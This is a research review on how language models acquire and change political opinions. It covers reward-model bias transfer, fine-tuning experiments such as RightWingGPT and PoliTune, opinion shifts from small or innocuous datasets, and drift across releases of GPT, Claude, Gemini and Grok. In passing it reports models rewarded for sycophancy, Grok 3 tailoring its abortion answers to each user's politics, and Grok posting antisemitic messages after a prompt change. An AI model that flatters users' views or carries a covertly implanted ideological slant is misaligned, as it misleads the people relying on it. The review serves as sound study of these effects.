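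These experiments show that the underlying model can affect a reward model's values even when the preference data are the same. This makes pretraining a more plausible source of the political lean in the fact-trained models, whose training data contained almost no politics. However, the experiments don't show that a political lean is inherited in the same way, since preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not a position on taxes or immigration.

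### Does the leaning reach the language model?

In theory, a reward model's opinions should pass to the language model trained on its scores. At the RLHF optimum, a difference in reward between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scored one by exp(difference / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this relationship to trace how a systematic shift in raters' judgments can change a language model's answers through the reward model. The reward models trained on facts scored left-leaning statements on labor unions 0.23 higher on average than right-leaning ones. If the same gap applied to full answers, training to the optimum with β = 0.1 would move an evenly divided language model to 91% left-leaning answers on that topic.

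A base model's leaning can also affect a language model twice. If the language model and the reward model are both built from the same left-leaning base model, the language model starts with that lean and the reward model then rewards it.

But some biases in a reward model cancel out during training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that a recent reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. If every answer to a prompt gets the same bonus, their relative probabilities don't change, so the language model learns nothing from it. The reward model also scored an answer higher with the prompt it was written for than with a version that changed the person's race or gender. This bias can affect training because it rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.

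The best experimental evidence that biases transfer from reward models to language models concerns style and sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) edited a reward model to reduce its preference for long and sycophantic answers, then trained two small language models with either the original or the edited version. The models trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, and their answers were no worse. Only the reward model differed, so its biases must have affected the language models.

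For opinions, the evidence is weaker, and some of it points the other way. Starling did not adopt its reward model's ranking of countries. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts rarely asked about countries in this way, which is plausible, though they compared released models and did not run a controlled experiment. Training can act on a preference for long answers with almost any prompt, because the answers usually differ in length, but it can act on a preference between countries only when the answers compare countries.

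Even on political prompts, a reward model's lean can shift a language model only if the language model produces answers that differ in stance. This may be why PPO hardly changed the stances of the WildChat-trained models that Bhatia and colleagues studied. The pairs Fulay and colleagues used also contain no balanced answer. A reward model could prefer left-leaning statements to right-leaning ones but score a summary of both sides higher still, and training with that reward model would then make a language model more neutral.

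Christian and colleagues expect the values they found to show up in language models, but they did not train any language models on their reward models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed language models through post-training and found that the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects on how the models balanced competing values than the feedback dataset or the alignment method did. This fits the idea that values persist from pretraining, but the language models could have kept those values from their own base models, without any influence from a reward model.

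*BiasReducer*'s approach could test this for politics. Researchers would edit only a reward model's political lean, train one copy of a language model with the original reward model and another with the edited one, and compare the copies' answers to political questions. The training prompts would need to include political questions, and the language model would need to give answers on both sides as well as balanced ones.

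## How easily can further training change a model's opinions?

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, to give it a house style or more knowledge of their business. Fine-tuning works like alignment training but uses far less data. Researchers have used it to give models political opinions on purpose, and have found that it can also change a model's opinions by accident.

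### Partisan models made on purpose

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) built RightWingGPT as a political opposite to ChatGPT, which had scored as left-leaning on 14 of 15 political orientation tests. Rozado fine-tuned a close relative of ChatGPT on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer right-leaning answers, adding reworded questions to enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers, including on tests kept out of the training data.

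In a later study, Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5 on larger collections of magazine articles, book excerpts and machine-written answers. LeftWingGPT was trained on 7.6 million tokens and RightWingGPT on 6.8 million, each roughly a millionth of the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3. Both moved towards their intended sides on the 11 tests. DepolarizingGPT, trained on 17.1 million tokens of text meant to combine left-wing and right-wing views, ended up closer to the centre. Rozado presents these results as positions on the tests' charts, which show the direction of each shift more clearly than its size.

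Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions about a single topic, such as immigration, with answers that all leaned the same way. They used GPT-4 to label the models' free-text answers on six topics and scored each model from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). On the economy, right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5's score by nearly 2, the maximum possible.

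Training also shifted the models' answers on topics it left out. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science, even though the researchers had removed training questions that touched on other topics. A hundred examples were enough to shift answers on other topics, and the effect persisted when partisan examples made up only 2% of the training data. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it was not fully independent, but human annotators and two other models largely agreed with its labels.

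In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda compared training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on example answers with training them on preference pairs. The example answers were 9,000 posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and 11,000 from left-leaning parts of Reddit, each matched with a question it could answer. The preference data consisted of 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs. A single graphics processor was enough for the training. Both kinds of data moved the models to the intended side of the Political Compass. Training on raw posts without questions was much less effective.

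GPT-4 also scored the right-trained Llama model close to 20 on a scale where 10 is neutral and 20 is strongly right-leaning. The score is based on only five prompts, two of them identical, about subjects such as Donald Trump and the model's own ideology. It shows little more than that the model learned to sound partisan when asked directly about politics.

Training on the social media posts also affected writing quality. One model trained on them answered a question about inflation with "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The model trained on preference pairs gave a fuller argument, but a larger model had written the answers in those pairs, so the better writing may come from the better examples rather than from preference optimisation.

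### Can a model learn finer distinctions than left and right?

In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos tried to train models to take one of five political positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 American politicians and placed each politician on the scale by the bills they had co-sponsored. This gave between 2,093 and 6,843 questions and answers per position. They also added tasks such as ranking statements and completing sentences from party manifestos. They trained a separate version of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for each position.

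Training separated distant positions much better than a prompt that named the position did. On the 20-point economic scale of the Political Compass, the gap between the progressive-left and centre versions was 2.4 points with prompts alone and 7.4 points after training. Neighbouring positions remained hard to tell apart. The progressive-left and left-wing versions differed by only 1.0 point and the two right-wing versions by 1.9, and neither difference was statistically significant.

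In a simulated vote, training did not make the models better imitations of the politicians they had learned from, even though it had greatly shifted their answers on a questionnaire. The models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 bills in Congress, and the researchers placed them on the same scale as real politicians. The study counted a model as matching its position if its score was within one standard deviation of the average for the real politicians. The published scores met this standard in 7 of 15 cases both with prompts alone and after training. The prompts named the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could do fairly well by voting along party lines.

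These studies give almost no evidence on whether the models became less capable. Agiza and colleagues compared answer quality only through examples, and Paschalides and colleagues used three tasks, all of them political.

### From English to other languages

A model that learns an opinion in English might keep its old opinion in French. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) tested this in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* by training Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 on statements from English-language party manifestos. Each dataset had 20,000 pairs of answers, one agreeing with a statement and one disagreeing, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. They then asked the models for their views on 239 policy statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

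The opinions moved in all five languages, mostly by similar amounts. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-trained Llama model's opinion on expanding the welfare state. Right-leaning training had a much larger effect than left-leaning training, probably because both models started on the left and had less room to move further left. Weeber and colleagues did not test general ability either, though training hardly changed the share of valid answers.

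The shift was weaker when the models wrote opinionated summaries instead of agreeing or disagreeing. The right-trained versions leaned left the least, as intended, but almost all the models still leaned left. Training on 20,000 pairs could therefore reverse a model's answers on many policy questions without changing the side it took in its own writing. The training consisted entirely of agreeing and disagreeing, which may be why its effect carried over better to other languages than to writing summaries.

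All five languages are Western European and well represented in training data, so the result may not extend to Arabic or Chinese. But it means that a developer who adjusts a model's politics for English speakers will probably adjust them for German speakers too.

### Economics lessons and favourite songs

In all these studies, the researchers chose the training data for its political content. Graham and colleagues asked what happens when the data look like ordinary business material. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, each of which passed content moderation and kept to one subject. One set paired 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that had a free-market slant. The answer about the best tax base, for example, recommended low rates and warned about the costs of taxing capital. A second set paired the same questions with left-leaning answers.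 Other sets covered business finance, personnel policy and musical taste.

A judge model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on ten kinds of political and social topics outside the training subject. In the table, negative numbers mean a shift to the right and positive numbers mean a shift to the left. The last column shows how often the models gave extreme answers to eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?"

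| Training data | Examples | Average shift | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 | 28% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 | 1% |
| Business finance, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 | 8% |
| Business finance, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 | 0% |
| Personnel advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.15 | 0% |

Training on 50 answers about pronouns, office attendance and exit interviews moved the model almost as far left as training on 200 answers about economic policy. The model's views also shifted on everyday subjects such as holidays and food, but hardly at all on neutral questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Musical taste had the most extreme effect. A version trained on 100 answers from someone who likes country music and dislikes "filthy" lyrics gave extreme answers to the open questions 51% of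 the time. None of these versions lost general ability, as their scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

Some of this material is not really "innocuous." An answer that recommends low taxes on capital is political, even in academic prose, and the diversity advice takes sides on disputed questions. Even so, the slant spread surprisingly far.

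Graham and colleagues suggest that the change spreads because the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person. But part of the change looks more like a loss of restraint. After training on right-leaning economics, the model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out far-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts designed to draw out far-left views. If the model were only answering as a conservative economist, it should not have become more willing to defend revolutionary violence.

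The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, which moved by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. It was smaller on OpinionQA's survey questions too, where GPT-4.1's partisan score went from 0.05 on the liberal side to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. In a survey audit, the right-trained model would therefore have looked close to neutral, although it volunteered extreme views in more than a quarter of its answers to open questions about groups of people and social issues.

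### The same examples in a prompt

A user can also put examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Graham and colleagues did this with the original GPT-4.1, using five of the training examples. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the shift that training had caused. On other topics, the shift was usually in the same direction as with training but much smaller, and the right-leaning economics examples had little effect on most of those topics.

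The researchers conclude that training amplifies the shifts in opinion that a prompt can produce. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt held five examples while the training used up to 200, repeated four times. A longer prompt might have narrowed the gap. It is more informative that prompting and training shifted opinions in the same direction, which suggests that GPT-4.1 already associated free-market economics with conservative views on crime or the environment, and that training increased the influence of those associations on its answers.

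### When the shift doesn't fit the data

If models infer a political identity from such small clues, they might infer one from a favourite sports team. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of an aligned Qwen model to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry predicted that the Southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

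Both copies changed in much the same way. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, and they supported abortion too. Their answers also became more scattered. The Southern copy sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and, when asked why, replied that "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Terry suggests that the copies may have lost some coherence, or may mainly have learned to state opinions, which the original model usually denied having.

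Another experiment changed only the style of the training text. A researcher had GPT-4o mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o mini also labelled almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass Test. The effect was smaller but still present when half of the excerpts kept their original wording.

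The researcher suggests that the same mechanism may help explain why assistants lean left. If raters reward a polite, careful style, and that style is more common among left-leaning writers, a model could learn the politics along with the style. The experiment supports this hypothesis only by analogy, since Trump's style belongs to one famous politician and no politician is known for writing like ChatGPT. The rewrites may also have conveyed more than style, just as many neutral-looking preference pairs can make a model more sycophantic.

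Graham and colleagues report one result against the idea that ordinary assistant text pulls models left, and one for it. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual ChatGPT style, with the same content, weakened both the leftward and the rightward shifts. If the style itself pulled models left, it should have strengthened the leftward one. Mixing the economics data with an equal amount of general assistant data removed most of the rightward shift, leaving it significant on only 2 of 10 topics, while about half of the leftward shift survived and remained significant on all 10. This second result is consistent with the idea, but it comes from one model and one mixture.

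### Changed opinions or changed test scores?

Fine-tuning on non-political data can also change a model's scores on political tests. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small aligned models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral. Neutral data significantly changed a model's score on the test's social scale in 15 of 16 cases, and political data did so in 13 of 16. On the economic scale, each kind of data caused a significant change in 11 of 16 cases. A second test, 8 Values, gave similar results. Kamal and colleagues doubt that these tests measure anything like a political view in a model, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

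This is a serious problem for any study that trains a model on one dataset and reports that its score moved. The Trump experiment is the most vulnerable to it, because its evidence comes from the Political Compass and it didn't compare its rewrite with one in another striking style. But Kamal and colleagues counted significant changes regardless of direction. Random drift can't easily explain why training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions moves a model in opposite directions, as it did for Chen and colleagues and in the economics experiment. The sports experiment also used a matched pair of datasets, but both copies of the model moved in the same direction, so the political interpretation of that result fails.

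### How firmly does alignment training fix opinions?

A hundred partisan examples can shift a model's opinions across topics, while the much larger set of ordinary preference data that Bhatia and colleagues used mostly left stances unchanged. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair rarely differ in stance, but the examples in a partisan set all push the model in the same direction. The number of examples is therefore a poor predictor of how much a dataset will change a model's opinions.

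Even a small political imbalance in ordinary alignment data could matter. Chen and colleagues shifted models with training data in which only 2% of the examples were partisan, and Ceron and colleagues count about 2% of Olmo 3's SFT examples as left-leaning and far fewer as right-leaning. The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues' examples were all answers to opinion questions, while a document can count as left-leaning for much weaker reasons. Rozado raises the possibility that ChatGPT's lean spread to other companies' models through training data that ChatGPT had written, but thinks it would be surprising if this explained the lean in all of them.

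These changes are easy to make, which suggests that alignment training mostly sets which opinions a model gives by default and leaves it able to give others. The model has already learned from pretraining how conservatives and progressives argue, so further training only has to make one side's arguments more likely. That would explain why a few examples in a prompt often move answers in the same direction. The ease of changing the default doesn't show where it came from, since a lean from pretraining might be just as easy to override as one from alignment training.

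A model's default opinions are not necessarily fragile in everyday use. A user who argues with an assistant does not change its parameters, and the models that Weeber and colleagues trained on thousands of right-leaning pairs still wrote mostly left-leaning summaries. The risk is that a company adapts a model and assumes that its politics stay as the developer left them. A firm that trains GPT-4.1 on fifty answers about personnel policy would need to retest the model with both open questions and a survey.

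## Do measured opinions change from one release to the next?

Unlike a company that fine-tunes a model itself, people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Grok rarely know what training was added, because developers keep replacing the model behind the product. If a new release answers a question about immigration differently, the cause could be new pretraining text, new alignment data, a new system prompt or a filter that alters answers before users see them. Comparing two releases often can't rule out any of these causes, whereas comparing a base model with its aligned version rules out the pretraining text, which both versions share.

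Old versions also disappear, so researchers can't check what a chatbot was telling voters last month unless somebody saved the answers at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, add that companies often update models without telling users, so a measurement can soon be out of date.

### ChatGPT's versions of 2023

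Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu gave the Political Compass Test to different versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for *"Turning right"?*, a 2025 paper in Humanities and Social Sciences Communications. Desmarais (2025) reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that they repeated the 62 questions more than 3,000 times with each model. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart but moved significantly to the right. GPT-3.5 moved further than GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's political views are shifting right, a new analysis finds*.

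ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right* identifies the versions as 0613 and 1106, which OpenAI released in June and November 2023. The researchers suggest that the shift could have come from different training data, interactions with users, or updates to the chatbot. Because a dated version's parameters stay fixed during use, interactions could matter only if OpenAI used the conversations to train the later version. The Political Compass is a weak measure of changes in opinion, since Kamal and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on neutral text often moves a model's score.

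Aldahoul and colleagues instead took 1,019 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT in real conversations, together with its original answers, and had three judge models label each answer conservative, neutral or liberal. The net liberal lean is the percentage of liberal answers minus the percentage of conservative ones.

| Version | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
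| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 8.2% | 75.0% | 16.8% | 8.6 points |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 1.9% | 86.7% | 11.4% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 77.9% | 12.1% | 2.1 points |

The June update made GPT-3.5 more neutral without making it more balanced, because conservative answers almost disappeared while liberal ones fell by only a third. GPT-4 was the most balanced, although it took sides more often than the June version of GPT-3.5.

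However, the two versions answered questions from different people. The collection includes 66 requests for alternate histories involving the Nazis, and models' answers on this subject tended to count as conservative. If more of those requests went to GPT-4, its net lean would fall even if the two models behaved identically. The 6.5-point gap suggests that the models differ, but some or all of it may come from the difference in questions.

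Five newer models from other companies all answered the same set of questions. Their net leans ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3, all above the 6.3 points for the original ChatGPT answers combined. These results show no sign of a general move to the right since 2023. They don't show how OpenAI's own models have changed, because no newer OpenAI model answered the questions. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another.

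### Evenness by release date

Phan and colleagues gave their mirrored requests, such as to criticise socialism and to criticise capitalism, to 23 model releases from four companies. The table shows some of the scores for helpfulness (how directly the models helped) and sentiment (how similar their rhetoric was on the two sides).

| Release | Average | Helpfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.8% | 53.5% | 28.1% |
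| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
| o3 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 72.3% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 85.3% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| Grok 3 | 54.4% | 78.5% | 30.4% |
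| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 87.6% | 47.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

Scores change between releases, but they show no steady trend. OpenAI's average rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then lost nearly all of that gain over the next two releases. Anthropic's scores mostly rose, Google's fell, and xAI's rose and then fell. Much of the change is in helpfulness, which measures how readily a model writes the one-sided text users ask for. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, for example, helpfulness fell 36 points, while sentiment consistency fell only 7.

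These scores measure even treatment, not political lean. A model that attacked socialism and capitalism with equal force would score well, yet it could still choose the left-leaning option on most survey questions. The ranking of releases also depends on the test. OpenAI's evaluation found more bias in o3 than in GPT-4o, but o3 scores 20 points higher here. One likely reason is that OpenAI penalizes a model for presenting political opinions as its own, whereas a model scores well on the mirrored requests by arguing the side it was given.

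### Drift from week to week

More frequent measurements can show whether answers change gradually or all at once. Every week for 36 weeks, *Changing Tunes* asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions about real regulatory changes. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases, which suggests that the developers' changes caused them but doesn't show which changes mattered.

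Other shifts can't be traced to a known release. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) queried twelve models almost daily. According to Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, the study found both gradual drift and abrupt changes, and known updates explained only some of the abrupt changes.

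Vasilyev then ran a similar test on the chat products of autumn 2026. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October, Vasilyev asked Gemini Flash 3.6, a Mistral chatbot, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5 to judge 40 actions by recent US presidents. The chatbots scored each action's long-term effect on the country from −5 to +5. They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Three products changed during the month, with little or no sign of it on the screen:

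- Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat service. The average size of the scores for presidential actions, ignoring their sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.
- Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later end date for its training data on six days. On those days it described the reforms as less contested and their effects as smaller, while its scores for presidential actions barely changed.
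- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days just before the release of Opus 5.5. At the higher effort setting, the share of zero scores was 14.3% on those days and 2.5% on the other days before the release.

Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, so the cause of the last shift is unknown. Vasilyev found the five unusual days by looking through the data, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern. But a comparison of all the days before the release with all the days after it also showed a significant difference on 11 of 12 measures.

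All the chatbots still scored the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positively on average and those of both Trump administrations negatively. For most of them, answers given 25 days apart differed less than answers from different companies' chatbots. The scores are for specific actions, which Claude Opus 5 helped select, so they don't place the models on a left–right scale. But the results do show that researchers studying a chat product can unknowingly measure two different systems.

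### Grok's changes

Grok shows the clearest change between releases of one product, but the average score obscures it. Timoneda had saved conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026 and repeated the script with Grok 4.3 in July. Higher scores mean more support for legal abortion. With refusals scored as 5, the midpoint of the scale, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. The table shows only the answers that took a position.

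| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |

Grok 3 gave liberal and conservative users answers that matched their views. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but not for liberals. It also answered conservatives more often, and took a position with 62% of moderate conservatives by their second request for a direct answer. Timoneda concludes that the newer release leans more conservative. Its answers to liberals did move that way, but its answers to moderate conservatives moved towards the middle. The comparison rests on one topic and one judge model, and Timoneda had not planned it when collecting the first set of answers. Nobody can extend it now, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

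A test of equal treatment also suggests a large change. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired requests in 2025, and Grok 4.3 scored 53% when Phan and colleagues used the same public set in 2026. The two teams may have graded the answers differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of 43 points, since the scores for OpenAI's and Google's leading models differed by only 1 and 6 points between the two studies. On Phan and colleagues' own test, Grok 4.3 scored only 2 points lower than Grok 4, though versions between them scored much higher.

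Khetan and Khetan (2026) compare Grok with other companies' models in *PoliticsBench*. They put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios, such as a city voting on whether to shelter undocumented immigrants. Each scenario has four stages that press the model increasingly hard to take a position. Three judge models scored the answers on ten values, five associated with the left and five with the right. The combined score runs from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal).

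| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 |
| GPT | 29.1 |
| Gemini | 28.4 |
| Qwen, second version | 26.1 |
| Qwen, first version | 25.7 |
| Claude | 24.8 |
| Grok | −7.8 |

The judges scored a deliberately balanced answer at 15.5 on this scale, not zero. Relative to that score, the seven left-leaning models were 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok was about 23 points to the right. Grok's figure is the least certain. Its answers varied so much between scenarios that its average does not differ significantly from zero, and elsewhere the paper gives its score as −22.7 and −17.8. All three figures put Grok well to the right of the others.

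The table compares models at one time, so it can't show whether any model's opinions had changed. The Qwen pair may not be a test of alignment training. Khetan and Khetan call the first version a base model, but the names in their detailed results suggest that it may be an earlier aligned release.

Grok 4.1 Fast gave more liberal answers than conservative ones when Aldahoul and colleagues asked it the old ChatGPT questions. The judges labelled 20.4% of its answers liberal and 13.4% conservative, though that conservative share was the highest of any model. It leaned right on war and surveillance and left on criminal justice and the economy.

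### Announced aims and published instructions

xAI's public statements about its intentions for Grok can be compared with measurements of the model's opinions. The company's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too progressive. In 2023, after an early audit found that Grok leaned left, the company promised to make it more neutral. Timoneda cites later reporting by Thompson and colleagues that by 2025 xAI had moved Grok's answers to the right on a fixed set of questions.

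xAI has also published Grok's system prompts. One line, which Khetan and Khetan quote, allows Grok to ignore a user's restrictions if a subjective political question forces a particular format or a partisan reply. An instruction like this could change the result of a forced-choice questionnaire overnight while the model's parameters stayed the same. In July 2025 xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and removed it days later, after the chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X.

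These records show what xAI said it wanted and what some of its instructions were, but they don't explain why Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 differ. Timoneda accessed both releases through the developer API, where the consumer app's instructions would not normally apply, so the cause is more likely training or settings that xAI has not published. The direction of the change fits the company's stated aims, but as Timoneda notes, it could be a side effect of training for something else.

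The US government has given other developers a reason to change their models too. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not favouring what the order calls ideological dogmas, and its main example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

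In December 2025, the White House budget office issued implementing guidance that told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The rules apply only to models the government buys, not to the chatbots the public uses, but a company that sells to both has an obvious reason to train a single version.

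We can only infer whether the order moved any model's opinions. The order can't explain the shift in *"Turning right"?*, which happened earlier, in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order, but that doesn't show that they changed their models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots and concludes that, apart from Grok, chatbots had not changed significantly in response to politics in Washington. The small rightward drift in *Changing Tunes* is compatible with that conclusion, since a quiz taken once could easily miss it. The drift could have come from government pressure, from developers' own efforts to remove a left lean, or from changes unrelated to politics.
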